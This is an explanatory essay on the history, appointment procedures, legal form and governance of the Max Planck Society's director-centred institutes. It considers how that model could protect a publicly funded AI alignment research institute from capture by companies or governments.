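# Director-Centred Autonomy in Publicly Funded Research Institutes: The Max Planck Model and Its Use for AI Alignment Research

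## What a director-centred institute is and how the model began

A director-centred institute is a research institute whose directors, one or a few scientists, decide its topics, staff and budget. The best-known institutes of this kind belong to the Max Planck Society, a German association founded in 1948 that runs about 85 institutes for basic research, mostly with public money. It inherited the model from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which private donors and the Prussian state set up in 1911.

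The arrangement has three parts. First, the society looks for an outstanding scientist and builds the institute around that person, a rule now known as the Harnack principle after the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's first president. Second, funding is long-term and comes as a core grant, which is recurring public money for the institution as a whole. A project grant pays for one described piece of work over a fixed period. Third, the institute has scientific self-governance, meaning that scientists rather than ministries or sponsors decide on appointments, topics and quality. A scientific advisory board (Fachbeirat) of outside experts still reviews a Max Planck institute's work at regular intervals.

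Other kinds of laboratory lack one or more of these. In a ministry laboratory, officials set the tasks and can change them when the government changes. Professors in a university department that depends on project grants can choose their own questions, but only if a funding panel agrees and the work can be done in a few years. A company laboratory may have plenty of money and time, but the management can drop a line of work or hold back the results. Some public bodies share part of the design but have no director at the centre. An arm's-length body is funded by the government, but ministers stay out of its individual decisions. The Haldane principle is the British convention, now partly in statute, that researchers rather than ministers choose which proposals get funded. A funding council can be an arm's-length body and follow the Haldane principle, yet award only short project grants.

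Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of finding the ways in which a system fails to do so, and those findings can go against the interests of companies and governments. The company that sells the system wants to release it on time, and usually also controls researchers' access to it. Governments buy AI systems and want their national firms to do well, and a minister who has called a technology safe may not welcome a contrary result from the ministry's own staff. These interests can lead to capture, the bending of an institute's agenda or findings towards the interests of whoever funds or controls it. Capture doesn't require anyone to give an order, because it can work simply through which questions get funded the next year. A government-run safety institute, a state body that tests or studies advanced AI from inside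 a ministry or agency, has some independence from the companies but none from the minister, while a laboratory that depends on company donations has the opposite problem. The founders of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society worried about both kinds of dependence in chemistry research.

### Harnack's memorandum

Friedrich Althoff, the official in charge of academic affairs at the Prussian Ministry of Culture, wanted to turn the crown land at Dahlem, outside Berlin, into "a German Oxford", but little had been done when he died in 1908. The following year, Prussian officials were looking for a suitable royal gift for the centenary of Berlin University. The head of Kaiser Wilhelm II's civil cabinet sent Althoff's plans to Adolf Harnack, a theologian who also directed the Royal Library in Berlin, and asked him for a report. *One Hundred Years at the Intersection of Chemistry and Physics* (James, Steinhauser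 and colleagues, 2011), a history of one of the first institutes, describes what followed.

Harnack argued that whole disciplines no longer fitted inside the universities, either because no department could afford the apparatus or because the problems were too advanced for students. He also warned, in terms suited to his reader, that German science was falling behind in important fields at a time when every research result carried "a national seal". Much of what he wrote came from chemists, above all Emil Fischer, who had tried for years to get an imperial chemistry institute built, but the state lacked the money. Harnack therefore recommended starting with chemistry. Adam (2015) notes in *Wissenschaftsförderung im Deutschen Kaiserreich* that Harnack also drew on earlier plans by the ministry official Hugo Krüss and held up the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research and the Carnegie Institution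 of Washington as American examples. The Carnegie Institution had begun in 1902 with 10 million dollars, then worth more than 40 million marks.

Harnack wanted the state and wealthy citizens to fund the institutes together because he saw a danger in depending on "clique and capital", as he wrote to the Minister of Culture in January 1910. Historians read the phrase slightly differently. James and colleagues think it explains why the Society sought the state's protection, because public money would keep rich donors in check. Trischler (2015), in *Harnacks „Großbetrieb der Wissenschaft“ in der Kaiser-Wilhelm-/Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, takes it to cover politics and bureaucracy as well as industry and high finance, and treats private gifts as Harnack's counterweight to state support. On either reading, the safeguard was to have two sources of money, and it would last only as long as both could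 pay.

### Who paid, and what they received

The Kaiser announced the plan at the university's centenary on 11 October 1910 and could already report pledges of around 10 million marks. The organisers had thought they needed six million to begin, according to Adam. He explains that the state had to work hard for the money because German donors, though generous, gave to the schools, museums and hospitals of their own towns, and national appeals often failed. Prussian officials therefore went through mayors and the heads of regional councils to find the largest fortunes, which the mayor of Düsseldorf called "surrounding the noble quarry". The landed nobility gave little, but industrialists and bankers gave a great deal, among them Gustav Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, Wilhelm von Siemens and Franz von Mendelssohn. Many of the key donors had Jewish ancestry, and James and colleagues think that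 a good number of them hoped for recognition and opportunities that antisemitism denied them.

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society was founded at a meeting in Berlin on 11 January 1911. James and colleagues count 79 donors at the meeting, while the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society* gives the number of voting members as 83. The meeting adopted a constitution and appointed ten senators, and the Kaiser could appoint another ten. The senate elected Harnack president. The scientists who were to run the institutes had no official body of their own in the society.

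The Kaiser Wilhelm Society was legally a private association with a private endowment. Donors' money went into buildings, equipment and capital, while Prussia provided the site at Dahlem and promised to cover operating costs and scholars' salaries. Even in the best years, the institutes could not have run on gifts alone. Some of the salary money came through the universities. *The origins of the Notgemeinschaft*, from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, records that directors were paid as professors.

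The first two institutes opened side by side on 23 October 1912. Ernst Beckmann directed the one for chemistry, and Fritz Haber, who had recently found a way to make ammonia from its elements, directed the one for physical chemistry and electrochemistry. Fischer and his allies had planned a single large institute, but the money fell short because the imperial government refused to exempt gifts to the chemistry institute from tax. The shortfall allowed the Berlin banker Leopold Koppel to pay for a separate institute.

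Koppel made his funding conditional on the state matching his contribution to the running costs and on Haber being the director. The Ministry of Culture and the chemists' association both preferred Walther Nernst, who was more established. Koppel got his way only after Nernst withdrew in the autumn of 1910. Koppel gave 700,000 marks for construction and apparatus and another 300,000 when the builders overran the budget. His foundation added 35,000 marks a year for ten years, which at first covered about half of the institute's expenses. Prussia paid the rest, including the director's salary.

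In return Koppel received an exemption from the gift tax, which the donors to the neighbouring institute had not obtained, and a personal introduction to the Kaiser, who named no other donor in his speech at the opening. He also chaired the board that held executive authority over the institute, which legally came under his foundation, not the Society. Koppel had a business motive too. He controlled the Auergesellschaft, a gas-lighting company that Haber had advised since 1908, and he hoped to bind Haber closer to it after Haber had turned down a post as head of its laboratories. This succeeded only in part. Haber transferred to the company the patent on a whistle for detecting methane in mines, but the whistle never sold widely. During the war the company made gas masks on a large scale, and Haber's institute tested them.

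Koppel did not get a say in the research. Haber had worked with the chemical firm BASF on ammonia and had disliked its limits on publishing his results. His conditions for coming to Berlin included lifelong tenure as a Prussian civil servant, adequate operating funds to use as he saw fit, and freedom to choose his projects and staff. He also helped shape the institute's charter, and did not want either donors or other scientists to supervise him. He wrote to his fellow chemist Richard Willstätter of his "grave misgivings" about any body of colleagues from the same discipline that could affect the operation of an institute. Under the charter, the director alone appointed the scientific staff and was free to choose and pursue his projects within the budget. A scientific advisory board of twelve could make suggestions, but James and colleagues say that in practice it kept "an ornamental character".

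So the sponsor influenced the science mainly through the choice of director, and Koppel had chosen Haber before the institute existed. Haber was formally free, but his patrons could still influence his work. He developed the methane whistle because the Kaiser had used the opening ceremony to ask German chemists for a safer detector, and he spent much of the next year on it.

### War, inflation and the turn to the state

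During the First World War, Haber turned the institute over to military work, and from early 1915 increasingly to poison gas and defences against it. By February 1916 the institute was working almost entirely for the army, which funded it, and in 1917 it came under military command. Its staff grew to about 1,500. The Koppel Foundation made muted complaints. The charter was written to protect the director from interference by others, so it did not prevent a change that the director himself wanted. Most of the Society's other institutes tried to continue their pre-war research, so the conversion reflects Haber and the military value of his field more than the Society as a whole.

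The lasting damage to the Society's independence was financial. The Society had put part of its money into war loans, which were lost, as the Max Planck Society's *Geschichte der Kaiser Wilhelm Gesellschaft* notes. Inflation followed. Interest on an endowment is more or less fixed, while salaries and the cost of materials rise with prices, so the institutes ran short of money well before the currency collapsed.

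The accounts of Haber's institute show how quickly its funding fell short. Between spring 1919 and spring 1920 it spent about 599,000 marks, 146,000 more than it took in. The next year spending rose to 877,000 marks and income fell to 386,000. Koppel's 35,000 marks a year had covered half of the budget in 1911–12 but covered only about 5 per cent in 1921–22, after which his ten years of payments ended. In January 1923 Haber had to ask the Society for more money. The year's budget had reached 5,950,000 marks, and he complained that even if the Society sent the whole amount at once, it would cover only a quarter of the need by the time it arrived. Albert Einstein directed an institute for physics that had no building and funded other people's research. In a short newspaper article, *Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics*, Einstein (1923) compared an earlier annual budget of 75,000 marks with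 the past year's 300,000, which was worth far less than 1,000 marks in gold.

Talks about a rescue had begun in the summer of 1920. In 1922 the Reich, as the German federal state was called, and Prussia agreed to share responsibility for covering the deficits of the Society and its institutes. This was probably the most important financial event of the period for the model. The state had paid running costs before, but the Society had also had financial support from a private endowment, whereas now the state covered any shortfall.

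The agreement left out Haber's institute, which was still legally separate. For a while the institute relied on 500,000 marks from federal funds meant for the Emergency Association of German Science, a new body which Haber had helped create and whose elected panels of scientists awarded grants. An official at the federal interior ministry offered three options: the institute could join the Society, come directly under the Reich, or continue to rely on the Emergency Association. Haber was reluctant to give up his independence, but only joining the Society proved politically possible. In December 1922 the two governments covered 6 million marks of the deficit in equal parts, and the institute became an ordinary member of the Society.

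The Society continued to receive private money. When Munich tried to hire away the aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl during the hyperinflation, the Society's general secretary, Friedrich Glum, kept him in Göttingen with a new institute. Trischler reports that Glum obtained 500 million marks for it from the Reich, equivalent to 100,000 gold marks, and a gift of the same size from the industrialist Walter Hoene. Between 1924 and 1930 Glum tripled the Society's membership, which brought in dues and contacts. Industry also helped shape new institutes for iron, leather, fibres and other materials. By 1931 the Society had 32 institutes.

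The short biography in the Max Planck Society's *Adolf von Harnack* goes further and describes the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under Harnack, its president until 1930, as funded mainly by private wealth. That fits the founding years much better than the 1920s. James and colleagues put federal funding at roughly 80 per cent by 1932. This figure is probably the Reich's share of the public support, which Prussia had once provided alone.

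Dependence on two governments left the Society exposed to budget cuts, even in a democracy well disposed to science. Archivportal-D's *Denkschriften für Parlamente, Behörden u. ä* lists a Society paper from April 1929 on the state of its finances after cuts by the Reich and Prussia. The cuts therefore began before the Wall Street crash. Both governments were still cutting when the physicist Max Planck succeeded Harnack in 1930, and membership dues were falling too.

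### The Scientific Council and the society today

By the late 1920s directors had a great deal of freedom inside their institutes but very little formal say in the Society that ran them. In 1928 Haber started a petition for a change. Only 13 of the 30 directors signed it, which suggests that not all of them felt the need, but it led to the Scientific Council, which began work in 1929. The Council, divided into three sections by field, gave the scientific members a common voice and the directors more influence with the president. In 1911 Haber had wanted no committee of colleagues involved in his laboratory, and the Council was consistent with this because it dealt with the affairs of the Society, while each director kept control of his own institute. The Council completed the third part of the model, scientific self-governance, at least on paper, but it had only about four years before the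 National Socialists took power and the Society's autonomy gave way.

After the war, the American authorities wanted to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, but the British arranged a successor under a less compromised name, the Max Planck Society. MacTutor's *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society* dates the first step to September 1946, in the British zone. All the Western Allies eventually accepted the new society. It kept the old society's Scientific Council, which is still one of its main organs.

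The society now employs more than 20,000 people. Its three sections cover biology and medicine; chemistry, physics and technology; and the humanities and social sciences. Its institutes study subjects ranging from plasma physics and biochemistry to art history and intelligent systems. Haber's institute is still in Dahlem and has carried his name since 1952. It no longer has a single head. In 2011, its centenary year, five directors of equal rank ran it, each with a department.

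## Choosing a director and building the institute around them

By about 1930 the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had a standard formula about its directors but no name for it. The name "Harnack principle" came later, and Laitko (2015), in *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen*, finds it unclear when.

Harnack put an early version of this idea into his memorandum of 1909. He wanted the director to be a man who had already had great success in experimental science and who would choose assistants for shorter or longer periods. If possible, nobody else would have a post for life, and there would be many places for young scholars, so that the institute could always turn to new questions. In *Der Antriebsmotor der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2015), Reimar Lüst, a physicist who became president of the Max Planck Society in 1972, treats this passage as the guiding rule for founding institutes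 and credits the society's success to it.

The sentence people usually quote dates from 1928, when Harnack told the Society's general meeting in Munich that the director was so much the main figure that one could also say "the society chooses a director and builds an institute around him". Two years later Glum, the general secretary, published a stronger version. He reported that Harnack often said the Society should not build institutes and then look for a suitable man, but "first find the outstanding man" and build the institute around him. Harnack's sentence loosely described what the Society did, and Glum turned it into an instruction with a fixed order. In 1932 Max Planck, by then president, described the director as "the soul of the institute" and the master of the house, who chose its tasks and answered for its results. Planck also said that the director had to keep to the statutes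 and the budget he was given.

### Fact and symbol

The historian Rudolf Vierhaus proposed in 1989 that people stop using the term "Harnack principle" because he could find no definition strict enough to make it a usable concept. He also doubted that Harnack would have called his remark the guiding principle of the institutes, because every decision to found one had rested on several arguments. In 2000 another historian, Rüdiger vom Bruch, suggested that historians examine whether the principle had hindered the growth of research outside the universities.

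The early foundings mostly support Vierhaus, and Lüst himself lists exceptions to the principle. The chemistry institute had a director, Ernst Beckmann, but also three other scientific members (the Society's rank for its senior scientists), Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Richard Willstätter. When the Society took over the Bibliotheca Hertziana, an art history institute, it made Ernst Steinmann the first director, as the donor required. It also created two institutes of international law to help the German government cope with the Treaty of Versailles. The principle fits other cases well. Harnack and Planck offered Albert Einstein an institute in 1913 to bring him to Berlin. In 1969 the Max Planck Society founded an institute in Starnberg for the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, to study living conditions in the scientific and technical world.

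According to Laitko, the term "Harnack principle" has survived because it gives a very mixed organisation a common identity. In 1964 the society's president contrasted a small bird observatory with the huge Institute for Plasma Physics, and in 1972 Lüst concluded that a single set of by-laws for all institutes made no sense. The people who use the term have related, though not identical, ideas in mind, and it reminds them of the society's history. Laitko distinguishes this symbolic side of the principle from its factual side, which is that the society turns a scientist's authority by reputation into authority by position. He adds that every hierarchical institution does something similar, so this alone doesn't make the society unique.

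Harnack also used symbolism to win over the universities and the Prussian Academy, which were competing for the same money. He presented the new institutes as the missing part of a plan by Wilhelm von Humboldt, the reformer behind Berlin University, who had written of "auxiliary institutes" alongside the university and the academy. Laitko, like the historian Bernhard vom Brocke before him, calls this a useful legend. Humboldt had described these institutes as "lifeless", giving anatomical theatres as examples, and wanted the state to supervise them so that the university and the academy could both use them. They would have had no research programme of their own, so they would not have needed a director to choose one.

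### How the society appoints a director today

The present procedure is far more formal than Harnack's sentence suggests. The journalist de Knecht (2018), in *A different kind of excellence*, compares it to a mating ritual. The Max Planck Society's *Evaluation* (2019), a brochure on how the society reviews its science, gives the main steps for replacing a director:

1. Four years before a director retires, the society asks the institute for a plan for the department's future research and, where appropriate, for names. The Max Planck Society's *Regeln zum Berufungsverfahren* (2000), its appointment rules, started this about three years ahead. Under those rules the institute must consider whether to fill the post at all, set up a smaller research group instead or close the department. It needs special reasons to continue the same line of research unchanged.
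2. The president approves the start of the search. The relevant Section, one of the society's three, then sets up a committee of scientific members and outside experts. The institute's directors may suggest names, but they and their scientific advisory board otherwise stay out of the procedure. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientific Staff*, elected representatives of the staff take part in appointment committees.
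3. The committee examines the research concept, the field's long-term prospects and the possible candidates, whom it may invite to a symposium. Once it has found a candidate, it obtains between 10 and 15 written opinions from outside scientists.
4. If the committee's assessment and the opinions leave no real doubt, all the scientific members of the Section discuss the proposal, and the Section votes. The society keeps no ranked list of candidates, so if this one fails, a new search begins.
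5. After a positive vote, the president negotiates with the candidate, including over the resources for the new department.
6. The Senate, which includes members from outside the society, considers the appointment twice. If it agrees, the president makes the appointment.

The Max Planck Society's statutes, *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft zur Förderung der Wissenschaften e. V* (2020), set out the formal procedure for appointing a director. The institute's director or board of directors makes a proposal, which goes through the president to the Section. Section members who work at the institute concerned cannot vote on the recommendation. The Senate decides, but should not appoint anyone against the Section's objection. This near-veto helps protect independence, because politicians with seats in the Senate cannot easily impose a candidate whom the scientists have rejected.

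The society no longer follows Glum's order strictly. It fills a vacant department only once it has a clear research plan for the whole institute. When it founds an institute, it normally discusses the concept and the candidates at the same time. Under what remains of the principle, the society takes up a subject only if it can recruit one of the world's leading scientists in it.

### What a director receives

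A director's most important right under the Max Planck Society's statutes is to decide what to study, along with the order and methods of the work. Directors also hire and dismiss staff and decide how to spend the budget, although the society's Executive Committee can restrict their spending for important reasons. They may accept outside funding with the committee's approval, but may not take out loans or make property deals. They must report to the president every year and open their accounts to the society's auditors. Directors can abuse such wide authority over staff, and the statutes give staff some ways to object.

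Zychlinsky, then managing director of the Max Planck Institute for Infection Biology in Berlin, gave de Knecht an example of free choice of topic. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering key genes in development, moved from studying fruit flies to studying fish. Zychlinsky thinks a scientist dependent on grants could not have done this, because funders look for expertise in the field an applicant wants to work in. This is a director's opinion about his own system, but it does identify the feature that would be hardest to reproduce with a short project grant.

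A scientific member of the Max Planck Society normally stays until retirement age and then becomes an emeritus, but the directorship has a time limit. The society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974) define directorship as the right and duty to manage an assigned area. Under the society's *Verfahrensordnung zur Übertragung von Leitungsfunktionen*, the Executive Committee renews it for another seven years unless there are grounds for a closer review, in which case the committee asks a scientific commission for a reasoned recommendation within three months. A scientist who loses the directorship still has a right to the opportunity to do independent research.

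Several directors now share most of these powers. Lüst recalls about fifty institutes around 1960, each under one director. The founding of the large Institute for Plasma Physics started a debate about whether a group should run an institute of that size. The society added shared leadership to its statutes in 1964, and in 1970 the Senate approved the first institute by-laws to provide for it, those of the Institute for Immunobiology. De Knecht puts the change in the 1980s, but Lüst, who was president for part of the period, gives the statutes and dates. Today each director heads a department, and a board of directors runs the institute, normally by majority vote. The board may elect one of its members as chair.

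Lüst considers the move from sole directors to boards the most important structural change in the society's first hundred years, and the right one, but he also sees a drawback. When a sole director retires, the society can fairly easily change the institute's direction or close it. A board stays in place when one member retires, and it must approve and nominate the successor. This protects the institute against the loss of one person, but it also gives the remaining directors a say over any change of course.

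### Choosing the person or the topic first

The argument for choosing the director first is that founders in an unsettled field usually can't tell which questions will matter in ten years, but they can judge who has been good at finding important questions so far. The method suits basic research that needs time and has no fixed duty to a client. It also keeps officials and donors from writing the research programme, although a donor can still shape the programme by choosing the director, as Koppel did with Haber.

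Choosing the topic first makes more sense when the work has to continue whoever is in charge. The two law institutes, for example, had a job to do for the government. Large equipment, such as a fusion experiment, also ties an institute to its subject for a long time. Lüst recalls that the physicist Werner Heisenberg wanted the Max Planck Society to take on plasma physics because he thought it had to enter research on this scale to stay at the forefront. Under a strict person-first rule, the society could pass over such a subject for lack of the right candidate.

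Founders can also combine the two. In 2010 the Boehringer Ingelheim Foundation, which was funding an institute of molecular biology at the University of Mainz, announced that it had chosen the Harnack principle. Laitko reports that the foundation meant it would set a very broad theme, find the best scientists within it and leave the aims and methods to them. This differs greatly from Glum's rule, but it may be more practical for a government that wants a certain problem studied without getting involved in the research.

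Researchers disagree about which alignment methods will work. This favours choosing people and letting them decide what to study within a broad theme. But if an institute also has to test new AI systems regularly, it needs a standing mandate for that work, so that testing doesn't lapse when a director retires or loses interest.

### Where the method fails

Searches can be very slow. Even when the society starts four years before a retirement, the search has to start again if a candidate fails in the Section. There also have to be enough people in the field who want the job. In 2018 the society had many directors close to retirement and, according to de Knecht, too few interested researchers. That February it broke with tradition by advertising worldwide for directors in the major science journals. Some people blamed the shortage on what had made the society successful, its isolation from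 other institutions and its focus on the individual. AI changes so fast that, if a search took several extra years, the research plan could be out of date before the director arrived.

The search can also stay within a small circle. The people who judge candidates are mostly senior scientists of the society and experts they respect, who may all know the same few candidates. In 2000, the Max Planck Society's Senate evidently saw this risk and asked for more outsiders on committees or as referees, an international survey of candidates and, in suitable cases, public advertisements. It also wanted a special justification whenever an institute put forward only one name and the Section confirmed it. The circle is at least not purely German, since the society reports in an undated portrait that a third of its directors have foreign passports.

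The shortage of women is better documented. The rules of 2000 told search committees to check every possibility of appointing suitable women. Eighteen years later, as de Knecht reported, women made up roughly 15 per cent of the directors in Zychlinsky's Section, which was at risk of missing its target of 20 per cent by 2020. Zychlinsky explained that women leave science after the doctorate at a higher rate than men, so there are fewer senior candidates, and that those who remain get offers from everywhere. Many also have partners who are scientists and would struggle to find jobs near an institute in a small town.

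These are real obstacles, but selecting people for their long records and established reputations also carries earlier inequalities forward. Lüst argues that the principle is incompatible with quotas but not directed against women, and cites Meitner's place at the chemistry institute. Meitner was the only woman among three scientific members there, under a male director, so her case is weak evidence that the principle is not directed against women. More recently, the Max Planck Society has described efforts by Asifa Akhtar, one of its vice presidents, to ensure that every institute has at least one female director, which implies that some had none.

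The last weakness is dependence on one person. As a rule, a research group ends when its director leaves, and the Max Planck Society presents the freedom to drop a subject at that point as part of the Harnack principle. This frees money for new fields, but staff can lose their group and a line of work can stop for reasons unrelated to its value. Einstein's institute barely existed apart from him. Its offices were in the attic of the building where he lived, and by Lüst's dates it opened its own building only in 1938, nine years after he ceased to be director.

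## Choosing the legal form and governing bodies

The Max Planck Society gets most of its money from the state but isn't part of it. It is a registered association (eingetragener Verein), the legal form that most German sports clubs use. It took this form from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which private donors had joined as members. The main practical effect today is that no minister is the society's superior. A government can order its own agency to drop a subject or merge with another agency, whereas the members of an association set its rules and elect the people who run it. The government therefore influences the society mostly through the grant and its seats in the Senate.

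### Members and property

The September 2020 version of the Max Planck Society's statutes sets out four classes of member. Supporting members, who may be individuals, companies or public bodies, pay yearly dues. Scientific members include retired scientists and some close colleagues from outside the institutes. Honorary members are researchers or patrons with special merits. Ex officio members are everyone who sits in the Senate, including ministers, and any institute head who isn't a scientific member. Each member has one vote, whether that member is a company that pays dues or a director.

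The Senate decides who may become a supporting member. It can also expel a member by a two-thirds majority if their presence would damage the society's reputation or interests. This control matters because the general meeting of members can amend the statutes by two-thirds of the votes cast, with no minimum attendance, and the statutes don't require a ministry's consent. If anyone could join, a well-organised group of sponsors could in principle rewrite the rules at a poorly attended meeting.

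Dissolving the society is much harder. At least half of all voting members must attend an extraordinary general meeting, and three-quarters of those voting must agree. The members would get nothing, because the assets would pass to a public body or another charitable organisation to support science.

The institutes normally have no legal personality, so the society owns their property. The annual accounts (*Jahresabschluss*) of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, as the society is called in German, list land among its assets at the end of 2025. A director manages an institute's buildings and equipment but can't take them away after a quarrel, and a minister can't sell them. But private ownership doesn't protect against every kind of law. In 2019 the Hungarian parliament passed a statute that took research institutes away from the academy that ran them.

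### The governing bodies

The general meeting is formally the source of the other bodies' authority. It elects most of the senators by secret ballot, appoints the auditors and approves the accounts. It meets only once a year unless the Senate or a quarter of the members demand an extra meeting, so it is poorly suited to monitoring the leadership between meetings.

The Senate makes most of the important decisions. Its members are the president, 12 to 32 senators elected for six years, and others who sit by right or by delegation. These are the chairs of the Scientific Council and of its three Sections, the secretary-general, one staff scientist from each Section, the chair of the society's general works council and up to five ministers. The Senate sets the overall budget, elects the president, and appoints and dismisses directors. It needs a two-thirds majority to found or close an institute,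 so just over a third of the votes can block either.

The president also needs two-thirds of the Senate's votes to be elected. He serves for six years and can be re-elected once for the term directly afterwards. He drafts the outlines of the society's science policy and can make urgent decisions alone, as long as he soon informs the bodies concerned. The Senate can remove him by a two-thirds vote after giving him a hearing, and he cannot vote on the removal.

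The Executive Committee handles the society's business under the president. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft (2026) listed nine members in July 2026: the president Patrick Cramer, five vice presidents, the treasurer and two others. Five are scientific members of the society, and the rest include the chair of Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board and the head of the machine-tool company TRUMPF. The committee draws up the budget and the accounts. It forms the association's legal board together with the secretary-general, who runs the central administration. The committee must hear an institute's head before cutting the budget the institute has asked for, unless it is cutting every institute equally. Directors therefore get a warning and can argue against the cut, but they cannot veto it.

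The Scientific Council consists of the scientific members of the institutes and one elected staff scientist from each. It discusses matters that concern all the Sections and can submit motions to the Senate. The three Sections have more influence because they advise the Senate on particular institutes and people. Their near-veto over appointing directors also covers dismissing them, but the Senate only has to hear the Section before it votes to found or close an institute.

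In practice, the central bodies have steered the research less than this list of powers suggests. According to the historical study *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* (2024), new lines of research often grew out of the institutes' existing work. The society could usually shape these changes itself, even when they were first prompted from outside.

### How many votes ministers have

The federal government may send two ministers or state secretaries to the Senate, and the culture and finance ministers of the states may together send three state ministers. The statutes give these members at most five votes and no veto. However, the general meeting can also elect politicians as ordinary senators for as long as they hold office.

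The March 2026 list of senators (Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, 2026) has 45 names, excluding honorary members and permanent guests. Five were serving members of a government: the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, one minister each from Bavaria and Brandenburg, Hamburg's finance senator and the premier of Saxony. The states may send only three senators, so at least one of the four state politicians must hold an elected seat. Two other state ministers attended only as permanent guests.

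The ministers hold five of the Senate's 45 votes, far too few to close an institute or choose a president. They also can't block a two-thirds decision alone, because even with the minimum attendance of half the members, or 23, stopping a proposal would take eight votes. Ministers can still persuade other members, who know that the ministers' governments provide the funding. But to impose a director or a topic through the Senate, they would need the support of many people who don't work for them.

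Business had more seats than government. At least seven of the 45 held or had held leading posts at large companies, including Siemens, Henkel and Boehringer Ingelheim. That may do little harm in a society with institutes in so many fields. An alignment research institute would face a greater risk if the seats went to people from the few companies whose systems it studied.

### What Article 5(3) protects

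The society's freedom also rests on Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees the freedom of art, scholarship, research and teaching. In a 1973 judgment on university governance, the Federal Constitutional Court defined scholarship as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth. The state may not tell people engaged in such work which questions to ask, which methods to use or which results to publish, though other laws and other people's rights still set limits.

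The right belongs primarily to individual researchers, whatever their nationality or rank. Universities and other research organisations can also invoke it for their scientific work. It applies against the state, so it doesn't directly bind a private sponsor or a company that employs researchers. It doesn't guarantee a certain budget or oblige the state to keep a particular institute open. A government that disliked an institute's findings would violate the constitution by banning them, but it could reduce a later grant and give a different reason.

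Directors have more scientific freedom than others in their institute. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's governance brochure lists individual scientific freedom among the society's principles and describes each scientist as free to decide on aims and methods. The statutes, however, give this freedom in full to directors, while other scientific members have it within the framework of the institute. Directors must help the remaining staff to develop professionally, but only within the institute's research goals. Staff who disagree with the management on an important scientific matter can appeal to the Section or attach a dissenting opinion to the institute's annual report. The right to record a dissent would be worth copying in an alignment institute, since a junior researcher may be the first to notice that a system is unsafe.

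### Other legal forms

A founder outside the Max Planck Society could choose among several legal forms. The table shows what is usual for each form in Germany. For the last four, an institute's own statute, charter or articles can change many of the details.

| Legal form | Who appoints the head | Who can abolish the body | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered association (Max Planck Society) | The Senate elects the president by a two-thirds majority | An extraordinary general meeting, by three-quarters of those voting, with half of the members present | Auditors whom the general meeting appoints; public audit courts can examine its use of grants |
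| State agency | The minister or the cabinet | The government, or parliament if the agency rests on a statute | The public court of audit |
| Statutory corporation | Its members or council, often with a minister's approval | Parliament, by changing the law | The public court of audit, often alongside private auditors |
| Foundation under private law | The board or another body named in the founder's charter | The foundation's own bodies or the supervising authority, on narrow legal grounds | The supervising authority or private auditors |
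| Limited company | The shareholders | The shareholders, normally by a three-quarters majority | Private auditors; public auditors too if the state owns or funds it |

A state agency gives researchers the weakest protection, because the minister who may dislike a result also chooses the agency's head. A limited company can protect them just as little if it has a sole shareholder, whether a ministry or an AI company, because that shareholder can replace the managing director at any time.

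A foundation is the hardest legal form to abolish and the best at holding to its purpose. These strengths help if it has a large endowment, but a foundation that needs a new grant every year can run out of money while it still exists in law. A narrow purpose can also become a burden in a field as unsettled as alignment.

The choice for a publicly funded alignment institute is mostly between an association and a statutory corporation. Parliament can write a corporation's independence into law and give it powers that a private association lacks, such as a right to inspect AI systems before their release. A later majority can repeal both the independence and the powers. An association's members keep control of its rules, but it would have to negotiate access to AI systems with the companies that own them.

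### Who supervises the president

An association's independence can make it unclear who checks its leaders. In 2024 the Federal Court of Audit, which examines federal spending, reported that the Max Planck Society lacked effective supervision and that its president in effect oversaw himself. This account of the audit comes from *Uncovered* (2025), an investigation by Germany's international broadcaster, DW, with the magazine Der Spiegel, into abuse of junior scientists at the institutes. DW puts the society's public funding at more than 2 billion euros a year.

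DW quotes the Court's conclusion but not its reasoning, though the problem is clear from the statutes. The president chairs the Executive Committee, which runs the society. He also chairs the Senate, which elects that committee, and the general meeting, which elects most of the Senate. The Senate must choose the committee's other members from among the senators, so they still sit in the body that should oversee them. In March 2026 the president, the eight other committee members and the secretary-general made up 10 of the 45 senators, twice as many as the serving politicians. The president also confirms the election of senators and breaks ties.

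The society's leadership had earlier taken a much more favourable view. In the foreword to the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's (2015) account of its governance, Martin Stratmann, then president, wrote that the statutes and other rules guaranteed balance and control without making the society too rigid for top research. The Executive Committee had already noted the account with approval. The account shows how the leadership understood its own system, but it isn't an outside check on whether the controls work.

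Some of those controls are real, including two Senate committees that handle matters a president should not decide for himself. The audit committee examines the accounts, the lawful use of the budget and the handling of risks and compliance, and can order further checks. The other committee sets the president's pay and approves his outside work. Each has two elected senators and one member from outside the Senate, and members of the legal board and employees of the society may not join. Hagen Duenbostel, who chaired the audit committee in March 2026, attended the Senate only as a guest. A third of the senators can also force a meeting if the president doesn't call one.

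Public auditors also examine the institutes. *Förderung von Forschungseinrichtungen der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2016), a report by Baden-Württemberg's state audit court (Rechnungshof), covered two institutes and a guest house. The auditors found room for improvement in how grant money was managed, how scientists' bonuses were handled and how outside jobs were approved. Their findings led to changes in the rules for managing funds.

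The 2020 statutes already included the two Senate committees, so the Federal Court of Audit presumably considered them insufficient. The committees weaken the claim that the president supervises himself on money and his own pay. The criticism is much more convincing for the rest of his work, including how the leadership handles complaints about directors. The audit committee reports to a Senate that he chairs, and removing him would take two-thirds of a body that includes his closest colleagues.

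The Bundesrechnungshof's annual report, *Bemerkungen 2024 zur Haushalts- und Wirtschaftsführung des Bundes* (2024), explains that the Court normally asks an audited body for a response before it settles a finding. Neither that report nor its May 2025 supplement lists an item on the Max Planck Society. This is weak evidence about whether anyone has fixed the problem, because the Court also sends separate reports to parliament and the ministries.

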